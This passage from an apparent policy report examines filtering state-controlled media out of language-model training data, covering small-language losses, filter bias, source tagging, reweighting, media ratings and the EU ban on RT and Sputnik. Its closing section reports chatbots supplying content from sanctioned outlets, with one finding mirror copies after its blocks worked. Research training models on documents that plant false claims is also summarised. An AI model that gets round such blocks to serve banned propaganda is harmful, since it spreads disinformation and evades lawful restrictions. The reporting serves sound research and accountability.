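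Human reviewers would not fully solve this problem, because people also disagree about what counts as support. Two coders disagreed on 16% of the cases, and a third coder settled them. Disagreement was rare on blunt claims, such as whether the Ukrainian army has a Nazi ideology (5%), but much more common on whether Western media censor important information (24%) or whether Russia's economy can prosper despite sanctions (25%). When the first two disagreed, the third usually decided that the page did not support the narrative. Human reviewers therefore tend to make the same mistake as the smaller models, and a developer who relied on a single reviewer would probably delete too much.

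### Losses for small languages

Excluding controlled outlets would delete about a tenth of the Uyghur pages in Li and colleagues' data but hardly any English ones. The table adds six other small languages.

| Language | Pages in the corpus | State media's share | Share deleted with controlled outlets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uyghur | 166,000 | 17.8% | 10.4% |
| Khmer | 1.59 million | 6.8% | 5.8% |
| Turkmen | 238,000 | 8.3% | 5.2% |
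| Belarusian | 2.1 million | 7.8% | 4.7% |
| Zulu | 127,000 | 4.5% | 4.5% |
| Maltese | 489,000 | 4.5% | 4.5% |
| Tibetan | 161,000 | 4.4% | 4.3% |

About 40% of the state-media pages in Uyghur and Belarusian come from outlets without a label. If a developer treated these outlets as controlled too, the share of pages the filter deletes would rise to 17.8% for Uyghur and 7.7% for Belarusian.

Excluding outlets that State Media Monitor classes as controlled or captured would shrink the Zulu and Maltese data about as much as the Belarusian data, because nearly all the state-media pages in Zulu and Maltese come from such outlets. A developer worried about authoritarian propaganda would not have these two languages in mind, since South Africa has the best press freedom score in Africa and Malta is in the European Union.

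Removing 5% of the pages in a small language may do disproportionate harm. Web text in such languages is scarce and often poor, as Li and colleagues note, and professionally edited news is probably among the better material. A model learns spelling, grammar and everyday vocabulary from news, as well as politics. To compensate for scarcity, Bergmanis and colleagues trained TildeOpen on the same small-language documents up to 2.5 times, which turned 0.5 billion tokens of Maltese into 1.1 billion. Repeating the remaining pages can make up for lost volume, but can't restore facts and words that appeared only in the deleted ones.

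However, filtering may also be most needed in small languages. Waight and colleagues expect an institution's influence on a model to be strongest when a language is scarce in the training data and spoken mainly in one country. Turkmen fits that description. A model trained on the state's pages will learn much of what it knows about Turkmenistan from them, but a developer who deletes them may have little other Turkmen text to train on.

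### Laws, weather and honey

Much of what state-controlled outlets publish has nothing to do with politics. Li and colleagues print four sample articles from their dataset, all from countries whose state media they class as controlled. One, from Azerbaijan's state news agency, is about how bees make honey. The others report on a fishing ban in Vietnam, the draw for an English football cup and a new album by the Nigerian singer Davido. An address filter would delete all four, though four examples are too few to show how much of the outlets' output is nonpolitical.

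Filtering by matching text can have the same problem, depending on which state texts the developer matches against. When Waight and colleagues used tightly scripted news as the reference, documents mentioning soccer or the weather matched about as often as the average Chinese document. Those documents matched more often when the reference was Xinhua and the main television bulletin, because these also cover ordinary news. A developer who added Xinhua's whole output to catch more of the state's influence would therefore also delete more harmless text.

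Government websites are also the original source of some information. A developer who removed gov.cn would probably lose the official text of many Chinese laws, along with public health notices and announcements about local services. The model would then have to learn about these from other sites, which may be incomplete or out of date. The vaccine study described earlier suggests that this loss could affect users.

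Li and colleagues cite research showing that governments mix entertainment with political messages to reach a larger audience, which is an argument for removing some of this material anyway. The mixing matters for human readers, who may come for the football coverage and then see the president's speech. It matters less in training, because the match report and the speech are usually separate documents and the developer can keep one without the other.

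### Who disappears with the deleted text

Filters can also remove more text about some groups of people than about others, even when nobody intends it. In the best-known example, Google researchers built the C4 corpus from Common Crawl and filtered it with a list of offensive words. According to Stranisci and Hardmeier, Dodge and colleagues found in 2021 that terms for groups vulnerable to discrimination became less common after filtering. A word list can't distinguish an obscene use of a word from its use in a medical article or a discussion of gay rights.

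Stranisci and Hardmeier tested seven filters on English web pages from August 2024. They identified the people named on each page, looked up their gender and origin in a database of 10.8 million people, and checked how many of the sentences mentioning them each filter would remove. "Post-colonial" is their term for people from formerly colonised countries and for certain ethnic minorities in the West. The table shows three of the filters.

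| Filter | Western men | Western women | Post-colonial men | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive-word list (also used for C4) | 2.3% | 4.2% | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| Similarity to Wikipedia | 15.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 11.2% |
| Similarity to pages linked from Reddit | 44.6% | 33.1% | 42.6% | 33.4% |

The word list removed nearly twice as large a share of the sentences about women as of those about men. The two quality filters, which keep text that resembles a trusted source, instead removed more sentences about men. They also removed far more text overall, so a developer who looked only at the filter meant to catch harmful content would miss most of the deletions.

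The word list would change the corpus as a whole only slightly, lowering women's share of mentions from about 21.5% to about 21.2%. A filter based on state control could have a larger effect in some languages, since it might delete most articles about people whom only state media cover, such as local athletes or provincial officials. Before running such a filter, a developer could repeat Stranisci and Hardmeier's test on the pages it would delete, although their database of people comes from Wikidata and is likely to cover small countries less thoroughly.

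Filtering out a type of text can also make a model worse at recognising it. Stranisci and Hardmeier cite a 2024 study by Longpre and colleagues, who found that models trained without toxic text were worse at identifying it. The same could happen with propaganda, though that would need to be tested separately. In *SWARM*, language models with no special training for the task outperformed classifiers trained on the labelled pages, and the researchers suggest that knowledge from pretraining helped. A model trained without Kremlin narratives might be more easily misled by one it found through a web search.

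## Alternatives to removing the text

A developer worried about state-controlled text can also keep it and change how the model learns from it or uses it. Mislabeling a newspaper then does less damage, because its text stays in the corpus. But most of these methods still need someone to classify outlets, governments or documents, and classification mistakes are harder to notice than missing text.

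### Telling the model where each text came from

In ordinary pretraining, documents arrive without their web addresses, so the model can only guess the source from the writing. A source tag restores this information. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) placed each document's domain, such as en.wikipedia.org, above its text for the first 90% of training. The model learned to predict the document but not the tag. The researchers left the tags off for the last 10% so the model would also work on prompts without them.

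A small model trained this way on 160 billion tokens scored 56.7 on average across ten standard tests. Without tags, the same model scored 55.7 after 160 billion tokens and needed 240 billion to reach 56.7. Tagging documents with scrambled codes instead of addresses also helped, which suggests the benefit comes mainly from grouping documents by source.

Tags also let developers steer the finished model. When Gao and colleagues put Wikipedia's address before a prompt, toxic output became several times less likely. On one test of common sense, the model scored 60.9% with the address of a trivia site and 53.6% with that of 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts. A developer could train on Xinhua's articles with the agency's address attached, then have the chatbot answer as if it were writing for an encyclopedia. Attaching the address takes no political judgment because it is a matter of record.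 The developer still has to judge which address the chatbot should answer under, but that only means defending one good source instead of a list of bad ones.

Adding a very coarse political label, such as "state-controlled" or "independent", to the web address may achieve little. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) found that web addresses sped up training but quality scores and topic labels did not. *Beyond URLs* (2025) found that detailed quality scores can also help, but coarse ones make no noticeable difference.

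*MAPLE* (Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos, 2026) is the closest test of a country label. The researchers trained models on English-language news tagged with its web address, country and continent, and asked them questions whose answers depend on the country, such as which agency publishes the census. Their largest model shifted towards the right answer for both countries in 24.1% of question pairs, compared with 21.4% for a model trained without tags but given the country with the question. The web address alone gave most of the benefit, and adding the country helped little. Tags could not make up for leaving a continent's news out of training, so they can't supply independent reporting that a corpus lacks.

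Tags can also do harm. In experiments with artificial languages, *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) found that models trained with tags were worse at interpreting short prompts than models trained without them, though they caught up on longer prompts. This could matter for chatbots, since many of the questions people ask them are short.

### Whether a model discounts a tagged source

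None of these experiments measured how favourably a model describes a government. To change that, a tag would have to make the model give less weight to claims from some sources, and the evidence on whether tags can do this is mixed.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, trained a model on statements about which made-up name belonged to which famous person. Each statement carried one of two tags, both random strings of letters. Statements with one tag always agreed with the facts elsewhere in the training data, and statements with the other never did. The researchers then trained the model on new statements that the rest of the data neither confirmed nor contradicted. The model absorbed those with the reliable tag slightly more. *Taken out of context* (2023) describes a similar result, in which models learned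 to repeat the answers of whichever invented news source had been right more often.

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) got a much less encouraging result in *Believe It or Not*. They trained a larger model on 40,000 documents supporting a false claim, each headed by a notice that the document was false. The notice weakened the model's belief in absurd claims, such as a wrong law of gravity, but had little or no effect on plausible ones, such as a golfer turning down a move to a rival tour. When asked directly, the model could identify the documents as untrustworthy, but it had still absorbed their content. Replacing the people and institutions in the documents with more or less credible ones made no difference.

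The two results may be compatible. In Krasheninnikov and colleagues' experiment, the rest of the training data contradicted the unreliable source, so the model had evidence against it. Slocum and colleagues attached a warning, but nearly all the new documents on the subject supported the claim. State media are more like the second case in a country where censors remove the contradicting text. Training rewards a model for predicting text, whether or not the text is true, and a state agency's articles are very good predictors of other text when thousands of sites reprint them. A model might therefore learn to rely on the agency's tag.

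Tagging text with familiar outlet names could also strengthen preferences that models already have. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026) describes a test in which models chose between news stories from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets. Most models preferred stories from the left-leaning and centrist outlets, even when the researchers attached those outlets' names to stories with a right-leaning perspective.

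A developer could label each document's viewpoint instead of its outlet. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model trains on political answers labelled from "strong progressive" to "strong conservative", and users then ask it for an "unbiased" one. The researchers know the labels are right because they had each answer written to express a chosen viewpoint. In a real corpus, someone would have to judge the viewpoint of every document, which is a harder political judgment than a blocklist requires.

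### Keeping harmful text so that the model can recognise it

Deleting bad examples can leave a model less able to recognise them, so some researchers have tried adding more. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025; not the WorldStateMedia team) trained small models on the same amount of clean web text plus varying amounts of 4chan text. They then used several methods to make the models less toxic. One was steering, in which researchers find the pattern of internal activity that distinguishes toxic from harmless text and push the model away from that pattern as it writes. The table shows toxicity scores from 0 to 100 on one of their two tests.

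| Treatment after pretraining | Clean text only | With 10% from 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Training on good example answers | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Training on preferred and rejected answers | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

Toxic text made the untreated model worse, but most of the treatments worked much better with it. Li, Chen and colleagues think this is because a model that has seen very little toxic text stores the concept of toxicity mixed up with other concepts, so steering against it disturbs those too. The benefit was greatest at around 10% toxic text and shrank with more. Strong steering made both models noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text.

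Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, reached a similar conclusion by removing text. They measured how often a model complied with harmful requests after unrelated training in mathematics. A model pretrained on ordinary web text complied 38.8% of the time, and one pretrained on only the safest documents complied 43.8%. Adding moderately unsafe documents, rewritten to explain why their content was harmful, lowered the rate to 33.6%. Also adding examples of refusals and moral explanations lowered it to 20.0%.

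These results may not carry over to political text. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that filtering did work for knowledge related to biological weapons, and suggests that it gives lasting protection against unwanted scientific knowledge but not against toxic behaviour. State media could affect both what a model knows and how it behaves. Deleting every copy of a false claim, such as that a hospital was a military base, might prevent the model from learning it. A habit of describing a government warmly is more like toxic behaviour, and the model might control it better if its training data included clear examples.

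Toxic text is also much easier to identify than state-written text. A slur is visible in the sentence that contains it, whereas a slanted article about a party congress may contain only true sentences and leave out the arrests. To steer a model away from state-written text, researchers would need examples labelled as state-written and others on the same subjects labelled as independent. This is much the same classification that a filter needs, though a few thousand examples might be enough. A direction learned from Chinese examples might not work for Turkish, and one learned from carelessly labelled examples might steer the model away from anything that sounds official, including laws and vaccine schedules.

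The amount of clean text matters too. Li, Chen and colleagues kept the clean text constant and added toxic text to it. A developer working on Turkmen has no comparable supply of independent journalism in the language, so the training data may contain few alternatives to the state's version of events. Li, Chen and colleagues also leave open whether their result holds for anything other than toxicity. A direct test would repeat Waight and colleagues' training experiment with scripted Chinese news, then check whether models trained on more of it were easier to correct.

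### Changing the proportions

A developer can also show the model some documents less often and others more often. Suppose a language has 1,000 pages of political news, 600 from state-controlled outlets and 400 from independent ones. Using half of the state pages would lower their share from 60% to 43% (300 ÷ 700). Showing the model each independent page 2.5 times on average, as TildeOpen's developers did with text in their scarcest languages, would lower it to 37.5% (600 ÷ 1,600). Doing both would lower it to 23% (300 ÷ 1,300).

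Weights can account for the uncertainty in an index, unlike a yes-or-no filter. In the earlier example, a developer excluded countries below 40 on the World Press Freedom Index, and each score had an assumed standard error of 4 points. The developer could instead keep a share of each country's news equal to the chance that the country's true score is above 40.

| Published score | News kept by a filter | News kept by weighting |
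|---|---|---|
| 44 | 100% | 84% |
| 42 | 100% | 69% |
| 39 | 0% | 40% |
| 36 | 0% | 16% |

With weighting, a fall in a country's score from 42 to 39, which may be only noise, removes 29% of its news instead of all of it. But weighting doesn't correct for biased raters. If an ally and a rival both deserve 42, and the raters give the ally 45 and the rival 39, the training data would include 89% of the ally's news and 40% of the rival's. The country score would also still penalise independent newspapers for their government's behaviour, so weights for individual outlets would be better.

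Some evidence suggests that proportions matter. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) compared the political stances in several training corpora with those of the models trained on them and found an average correlation of 0.88 across policy issues, though this doesn't show that the data caused the stances. For one family of models, the correlation was already 0.91 after pretraining and rose only to 0.96 with later training, so waiting until later training to correct a slant may be too late to start.

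Adding good text may help more than removing bad text. In experiments on a different subject, *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) found that adding invented documents about AI systems behaving well improved a model's behaviour more than filtering out discussion of AI systems behaving badly. For news, a developer could similarly license the archives of independent and exiled newsrooms, especially those that now block crawlers. This would be expensive, but invented articles would be a poor substitute. A developer who wrote them would be producing political text to influence a model, which is close to the practice the developer objects to.

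Someone still has to decide which outlets are independent. Radio Free Asia, which the US government funds, is an obvious source of Uyghur text to balance Chinese state media. Repeating its articles in the training data would add reporting that China censors, but it would also give a US government-funded broadcaster more weight to offset China's.

### Standards that outlets can choose to meet

A developer that wants to add good journalism to its training data, or repeat it there, could look for outlets that meet a published standard. Reporters Without Borders runs the Journalism Trust Initiative, which is based on a standard published in 2019. An outlet answers questions on topics such as who owns it, how it corrects mistakes and how it protects its editors from outside pressure. It publishes the answers, and an outside auditor can check them and certify the outlet. The auditor reviews procedures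 and doesn't judge whether particular articles are true. Canada's public broadcaster, CBC/Radio-Canada, has been certified, and Microsoft has used the scheme as a signal in its search engine, Bing. It is not publicly known whether any AI developer uses the scheme to choose pretraining text.

Certification suits weighting better than filtering. A developer can infer very little from a missing certificate, since an audit takes money and staff time, and an exiled newsroom may have good reasons not to reveal who works for it or funds it. But if a developer gave certified outlets extra weight, much of the benefit would probably go to well-funded organisations in rich countries. The organisation behind the scheme also produces the World Press Freedom Index, so a developer who used both would be relying twice on the same idea of good journalism.

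Wikipedia's volunteer editors rate sources in public. On the English edition, anyone can join the discussion of an outlet, and an experienced editor then summarises what the participants agreed. A list records the results, from "generally reliable" to "deprecated". Editors should normally avoid citing a deprecated outlet. The discussions stay online, so a newspaper that objects can read and answer the arguments against it.

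The list can also treat the same outlet differently depending on the subject. English Wikipedia's editors accept Xinhua for some routine facts but distrust it where the Chinese government has a stake. A developer could likewise keep Xinhua's football results and give less weight to its articles about Xinjiang. State Media Monitor labels Al Jazeera state-controlled, but Wikipedia's editors have long considered it generally reliable. Both judgments can be right, because a state-controlled outlet can still report accurately.

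However, the editors mostly discuss outlets that English-language articles cite, so few Khmer or Turkmen outlets are likely to have a rating. Other language editions have different editors and standards. *Language-Agnostic Modeling of Source Reliability on Wikipedia* (D'Ignazi, Kaltenbrunner and colleagues, 2024) describes a model built to predict reliability from how editors use a source across articles. The model scored about 0.80 out of 1 in English and other well-resourced languages, on a measure that penalizes both missed and false identifications. Matching that score was harder in smaller languages, where state media often supply more of the text.

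Commercial and volunteer ratings of news outlets have similar gaps. *Brand-as-Memory* (2026) compares models' trust in news brands with ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, an American website, but describes those ratings as contested and centred on the English-speaking world.

### Finding official wording wherever it appears

Waight and colleagues measured a corpus by searching for copied wording, and a developer could use the same search as a filter. The developer would only have to show that a government wrote or distributed the original, without judging a country's democracy or a newspaper's independence.

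The developer also has better options than deleting the whole page. The filter can cut only the matching paragraphs. It can also keep one copy of the official text and remove the others, so the model still learns what the government said without being trained on it thousands of times. Corpus builders already remove duplicates, but methods that compare whole pages can miss a paragraph that appears on many otherwise different pages.

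Such a filter would still leave much of the state's influence in place. It would miss paraphrases and translations, and a government that knew about the filter could use a language model to reword each script before sending it out.

The filter could also catch innocent text. News outlets abroad sometimes quote scripted articles, and a critical report may need to quote a long passage. Newspapers in free countries also reprint press releases from their own governments and police, and a consistent filter would treat those reprints the same way.

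The choice of reference articles could bring back the bias towards allies. Researchers can search for Chinese scripts because earlier work has already identified the articles based on them. There may be no comparable collection for Turkmenistan or Saudi Arabia. A developer who used only existing collections would filter text from the governments that Western academics study most, and might leave equivalent text from American allies in the data.

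### Showing the model every side's media

A developer can also leave the training data unchanged and control which documents a chatbot retrieves when it searches. Li and colleagues tested this with WorldStateMedia, their dataset of state-media articles, using 720 questions about 251 disputed territories. They asked a model, in English and in the claimants' languages, to choose which country each territory belonged to. In one version, the model was given articles only from the country whose language the question was in, so a question in Russian about Crimea retrieved articles from Russian outlets. In the other, it was given articles from a pool of all the claimants' state media.

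With the pool, every model gave more consistent answers across languages. The answers also depended less on whether the question was in the language of the country that controls the territory. But the English answers agreed less often with Wikipedia, which the researchers used as their standard of fact. Across both versions, giving the models state media lowered this agreement in 8 of 16 comparisons, raised it in 2 and made little difference in 6. Giving them Wikipedia articles raised it in 7 of 8, which is not surprising because Wikipedia was also the standard.

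The pool therefore made the answers less dependent on the user's language but not more accurate. A model that reads two governments' claims may give the same wrong answer in every language. Wikipedia is also an imperfect standard of accuracy, because who owns a disputed territory is partly a political question.

Models' answers in different languages diverged most when the models were given only one side's state media articles written in English for foreign readers. For two of the four models, the measure of bias then rose above 100%. A developer who pools sources should therefore check which audience each article was written for.

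All four models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B, date from 2024. Newer models may be better at weighing conflicting sources, but Li and colleagues leave repeating the experiment on them to later work. The experiment also didn't include a balanced mix of state media in the pretraining corpus.

Pooling removes the need to decide which government is more democratic, but someone must still decide who counts as a claimant. A people without a state, such as the Crimean Tatars, has no state media to put in the pool. Governments also publish very different amounts. For their comparison of Russia and Ukraine, the researchers had 215,984 English articles from Russian state media and 4,066 from Ukrainian state media. A search that picks the articles closest to the question could easily return mostly Russian ones, so a developer who wanted to include both sides would have to reserve places for each.

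## What happened when governments and platforms acted on such ratings

No developer is known to have filtered a corpus by one of the four ratings, so there is no record of how governments, outlets and raters respond when one does. But aid agencies, social media companies and governments have used similar ratings to decide what to fund, label or ban since the early 2000s.

### Aid that depends on Freedom House

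Congress created the Millennium Challenge Corporation (MCC) in 2004 to give large grants to poor countries that govern well. The agency publishes a scorecard for each candidate. Under the rules it used for most of the 2010s and early 2020s, a country had to pass at least 10 of 20 indicators, including one on control of corruption. It also needed more than 17 of Freedom House's 40 points for political rights or more than 25 of its 60 points for civil liberties.

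Passing either test is enough, so a country can pass with a lower total than one that fails. A country with 18 points for political rights and 20 for civil liberties passes with 38 in total, while a country with 17 and 25 fails with 42. The corruption test compares each country with the median for its income group, so a country can fail because others improved.

MCC's board makes the final choice, however, and can consider evidence that the scorecard's indicators missed or that arrived after the scores came out. It can use its judgement on a country just below a cut-off, which an automatic filter can't do. This discretion also lets foreign policy influence a process that Congress designed partly to exclude it. A government that disputes its score has no formal appeal, but it can lobby the board or complain to the organisation that produced the score.

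Some governments tried to raise their scores. Côte d'Ivoire set up a committee to study its Millennium Challenge Corporation (MCC) scorecard and push through reforms. Supporters call this the "MCC effect" and consider it a success, which it is if the reforms are real. But a government can change a law or a registration fee much faster than it can change how police treat reporters, so the indicators that improve first may matter least.

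The agency also depends on the organizations that publish its source data. Its freedom of information indicator used Freedom House's *Freedom of the Press* until that index ended, then switched to the World Press Freedom Index. A country's result could therefore change because Freedom House stopped publishing an index. The indicator for starting a business came from a World Bank ranking that ended in much worse circumstances.

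### How Doing Business ended

The World Bank's *Doing Business* report ranked 190 economies by how easy it was to run a company under their rules. Investors read it, and governments made a higher rank a national policy goal. India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, set a target of reaching the top 50. The bank also sold governments advice on improving the regulations that the report scored.

In 2020 the bank paused the report after staff reported irregularities in the data. It then recalculated the affected rankings:

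| Edition | Country | Published rank | Corrected rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | China | 78 | 85 |
| 2020 | Saudi Arabia | 62 | 63 |
| 2020 | Azerbaijan | 34 | 28 |

The law firm WilmerHale, which the World Bank hired to investigate, reported in September 2021 that the pressure to raise China's ranking came from the bank's own leadership. Chinese officials had complained about the ranking while the bank was asking its member countries for more capital. Aides to the bank's president, Jim Yong Kim, and its chief executive, Kristalina Georgieva, pressed the team to find ways to raise the score. The team changed its answers on starting a business, getting credit and paying taxes, which added about one point out of 100 and lifted China seven places. Georgieva denied acting improperly. By then she headed the International Monetary Fund, whose board reviewed the findings and kept her in the job.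 The bank ended its Doing Business report the same day it published WilmerHale's findings.

Some questions, such as whether a reform counts in this year's edition, have more than one defensible answer. The team raised China's score by settling enough of them in its favour, without needing to invent a law or bribe an expert. The change went uncorrected for about three years, and a developer who used the 2018 edition during that time would have had no reason to doubt China's score.

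The press-freedom and democracy indices are less exposed to this pressure, because their makers don't need the rated governments' votes to raise capital. V-Dem also keeps its experts anonymous and publishes their individual ratings, which would make it harder to change a final score quietly. State Media Monitor would be easier to pressure, since a small team decides each label and one decision can move an outlet across the cutoff. A government could also change what the team can see. As Singapore's Mediacorp showed, an outlet that publishes less about its funding can sometimes get a milder label.

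The bank's replacement, *Business Ready*, first appeared in 2024. It publishes its underlying data and scores each subject separately, so governments have no overall ranking to try to improve.

### Three platforms, three definitions

Social media companies have labelled individual outlets, which is closer to what a training filter does. Their definitions differed:

| Platform | First labels | Main test |
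|---|---|---|
| YouTube | 2018 | Does the outlet receive government or public funding? |
| Facebook | 2020 | Does a government wholly or partly control the editorial line? |
| Twitter | 2020 | Does the state control content through money, political pressure or control of production and distribution? |

YouTube's test is the easiest to apply, but it puts a label on both RT and the American public broadcaster PBS. The PBS label had different wording, calling it a publicly funded broadcaster, but PBS still objected that most of its money came from private sources and that the label implied government influence. In 2019, ProPublica, an American investigative newsroom, also found 57 channels that YouTube had failed to label, funded by governments such as those of Iran, Russia and China.

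Facebook's owner, Meta, consulted more than 65 outside experts and looked at each outlet's ownership, funding, newsroom leadership, editorial guidelines and governance. It also considered press freedom in the outlet's country, so a country rating could be one factor in the decision but not the only one. An outlet could appeal by pointing to a law protecting its independence, procedures that put the law into practice, and a credible outside assessment that they worked. These requirements are sensible, but they favour established broadcasters that can commission an assessment.

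Meta exempted American outlets from the start, including those the US government runs, because it judged them editorially independent. State Media Monitor also considered Voice of America independent at the time, but reclassified it in 2025. A blanket exemption for one country includes no obvious mechanism for taking such a change into account.

### Twitter and NPR

Twitter's written policy named NPR and the BBC as examples of publicly financed outlets that it would not label, because they had editorial independence. On 4 April 2023, some months after Elon Musk bought the company, Twitter labelled NPR "US state-affiliated media", a term it also used for RT and China's Xinhua. It then deleted NPR from the policy. NPR received about 1% of its budget directly from the federal government.

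NPR had no real way to appeal its label. One of its reporters emailed Musk, who replied that the label might not be accurate. Within days, Twitter changed it to "government-funded media" and gave the BBC and Canada's CBC similar labels. NPR stopped posting on 12 April, and PBS and CBC followed. On about 21 April, Twitter removed the labels from everyone, so the mistake about NPR ended with readers losing the warning on outlets such as RT and Xinhua, which the policy was originally for.

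The measurements are little evidence of whether the label changed anyone's opinion of NPR. Six months later, NPR estimated in an internal memo that leaving Twitter had reduced its web traffic by about one percentage point, but that was the effect of not posting. NewsGuard found that posts by the English-language accounts of Russian, Chinese and Iranian state outlets received 70% more likes and shares in the 90 days after the labels disappeared than in the previous 90 days. Twitter had also stopped limiting how widely it recommended such accounts at around the same time, so the figure can't show how much of the increase came from removing the labels.

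NPR could see what Twitter had done and object the same day, but an outlet that a developer removed from a training corpus would probably never find out.

### The EU's ban on RT and Sputnik

The European Union went beyond labels and banned the broadcasting of RT and Sputnik on 1 March 2022, days after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Member state governments took the decision unanimously in the Council, as Jourová (2022) explained on behalf of the European Commission in *Parliamentary question*. The Council has repeatedly extended the ban and added outlets. A list compiled by Science Feedback (2024) had 18 entries by July 2024, some of which also cover subsidiaries. It included the news agency RIA Novosti and the newspaper *Izvestia* but not TASS, Russia's other large state news agency, so it was not a complete register of Russian state media.

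RT France, the broadcaster's French subsidiary, sued, and the EU's General Court rejected all of its arguments in July 2022 (*RT France v Council*). RT France said the Council should have heard it before imposing the ban. The court replied that the situation was urgent and that advance notice would have undermined the ban.

The court applied the usual European test for restrictions on free expression, which must have a basis in law, leave the essence of the freedom intact, pursue a legitimate aim and be proportionate. It accepted as legitimate the aims of protecting public order and security in the EU and pressuring Russia to end the war. The court considered the ban proportionate partly because the ban was temporary and reversible, and because RT France's staff could still do research and interviews in the EU and broadcast elsewhere.

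The court also considered evidence about RT France itself. The outlet got its money through a Moscow organisation financed from the Russian state budget, and its editor-in-chief in Moscow had publicly compared the network's role to that of the defence ministry. The judges examined what RT France had broadcast around the start of the invasion and found that it supported Russia's justification for the attack. The court relied on evidence of both state control and content, neither of which a low index score for Russia could have provided.

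RT France appealed, but it closed in 2023 after France froze its bank accounts. The judgment still stands.

Enforcement of the restrictions has been weak. Three years after the first ones, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation that studies extremism and disinformation, found the sanctioned outlets still largely accessible across member states. Other websites also republish the outlets' material. DFRLab's *Sanctioned Kremlin-affiliated content persists via Pravda Network* (2026) describes the Pravda sites, which TildeOpen's developers blocked, as one example.

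### Whether the ban covers training data

The published guidance doesn't clearly support Bergmanis and colleagues' view that the law required them to remove the sanctioned sites from TildeOpen's data.

The regulation bars companies from broadcasting the listed outlets' content, and from acts that "enable, facilitate or otherwise contribute to" its broadcast. The European Commission's FAQ *Media* (2023) defines "broadcast" as distributing any type of content "to an audience" by any means, which can cover search engines, social media, hosting companies and caching services. An updated version, *Média* (2026), cites a recent Court of Justice judgment, *Ickeroth*, which defines an "operator" as anyone directly or indirectly responsible for making the content available or transmitting it to the public, whether or not for money. Neither version mentions AI training.

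Both definitions depend on somebody receiving the content, which suggests different answers for different things a developer might do:

| What the developer does | Does the public receive the outlet's content? | Likely position under the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Trains a model on RT articles | Not at this stage | Probably outside it |
| Releases a model that recites RT articles | Sometimes | Open to argument |
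| Publishes a corpus containing RT articles | Yes, by downloading it | Plausibly covered |
| Runs a chatbot that finds and quotes RT | Yes | Most clearly covered |

TildeOpen's own tests suggest that the second case would be rare for a model of its kind. Bergmanis and colleagues gave the model the first half of 965 training documents and compared its continuations with the real second halves. Only 51 continuations resembled the original closely enough to need a second look. Of these, 42 were computer code, mathematics or parallel translations, and none of the other nine was in Russian. The test used the filtered data, so it can't show how well the model would have memorised text from RT, whose wording other sites often repeat.

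A regulator could argue for a stricter reading. The Commission wants the ban interpreted in light of its purpose, countering propaganda, and a model that learned RT's claims could repeat them in its own words to millions of people. The phrase "otherwise contribute" is also very broad. But if learning from an article and later repeating its claims counted as broadcasting it, any European commentator who reads RT and agrees with it would be broadcasting it too. The Commission expressly allows journalists to use excerpts to inform their audience, provided they aren't evading the ban.

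Bergmanis and colleagues also describe the Latvian regulator's decisions to restrict further websites as binding across the EU. The Commission gives the website lists that national regulators publish a weaker status, calling them "indicative and non-exhaustive". But it says the ban extends to new domains that a listed outlet controls or that somebody uses to get around the ban, so copies of RT on an unlisted site may be covered too.

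Some of the outlets are also under an asset freeze, which forbids giving them money or anything they could use to earn it. A European developer therefore could not buy a licence to such an outlet's archive, even if training on a free copy turned out to be legal.

A cautious European company has good reason to remove the listed sites. The Council has named them and a court has reviewed the first listings, so nobody can accuse the company of choosing the targets itself. But the law is unclear and the company would be following its safest reading, so TildeOpen's example doesn't prove that other developers must do the same.

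### Chatbots that reproduced banned outlets

Reporters Without Borders tested the clearest case, a chatbot that searches the web and quotes what it finds. In June and August 2026, its researchers, working from France, asked chatbots for news from six sanctioned outlets, including RT, Sputnik and RIA Novosti. Aristegui Noticias reported the results in *Chatbots de IA sortean sanciones de la UE a medios rusos* (2026), as did Blick in *ChatGPT et d'autres IA ignorent les sanctions contre Moscou* (2026).

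| Chatbot | What it did |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT, Claude, Grok | Produced full press reviews with headlines, links and quotations |
| Gemini | At first refused to give links but offered a summary; complied in a later conversation |
| Vibe (Mistral) | Could not open several of the sites, then found copies on VKontakte and through an app connected to Telegram |
| Meta AI | Refused every time, citing the sanctions |

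The first three did not always mention that the outlets were under sanctions. According to Euronews' *AI chatbots serve up content from Russia's sanctioned state-run outlets, RSF finds* (2026), chatbots sometimes produced the summaries after reading pages that stated this explicitly. Vibe's result matters most for anyone planning to rely on a blocklist, because the content still reached the user even though the block on the original sites worked.

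The researchers asked for the banned outlets by name, so the test shows how chatbots respond to a determined user, not how often ordinary users see this material. Two other tests come closer to measuring ordinary use. ISD asked four chatbots about the war in Ukraine in five languages, and almost a fifth of the answers cited sources that ISD attributed to the Russian state, many of them under sanctions. Questions slanted towards Russia produced more of these citations. A July 2026 test reported by Euronews (2026) used claims from R-FBI, a sanctioned Russian organisation, including one that Ukraine was turning dead soldiers into meat products. Across five models and three languages, 16.6% of answers treated the claims in a way that could help the propaganda, for example by presenting them as a legitimate side of a debate.

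OpenAI told Reporters Without Borders that it took the findings seriously and would "look more closely" at them, according to The Insider, a Russian exile news site. Reporters Without Borders asked the European Commission to investigate OpenAI under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on large online platforms, and to open infringement proceedings over the other chatbots. On 31 August, two days before the findings came out, the Commission had designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine" under that law, giving OpenAI four months, until the end of 2026, to meet the extra obligations. The Commission already applies the broadcasting ban to search engines, so the designation makes it harder to argue that the ban doesn't cover ChatGPT's search results.

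Meta AI's refusals show that a company can comply by restricting its chatbot's answers, whatever is in the training data. Such a restriction is also easier to correct than a training filter. If the Council removed an outlet from the list, Meta could change the rule that day, but adding the outlet's text to a model trained without it would take another training run.

### China's limit on bad sources

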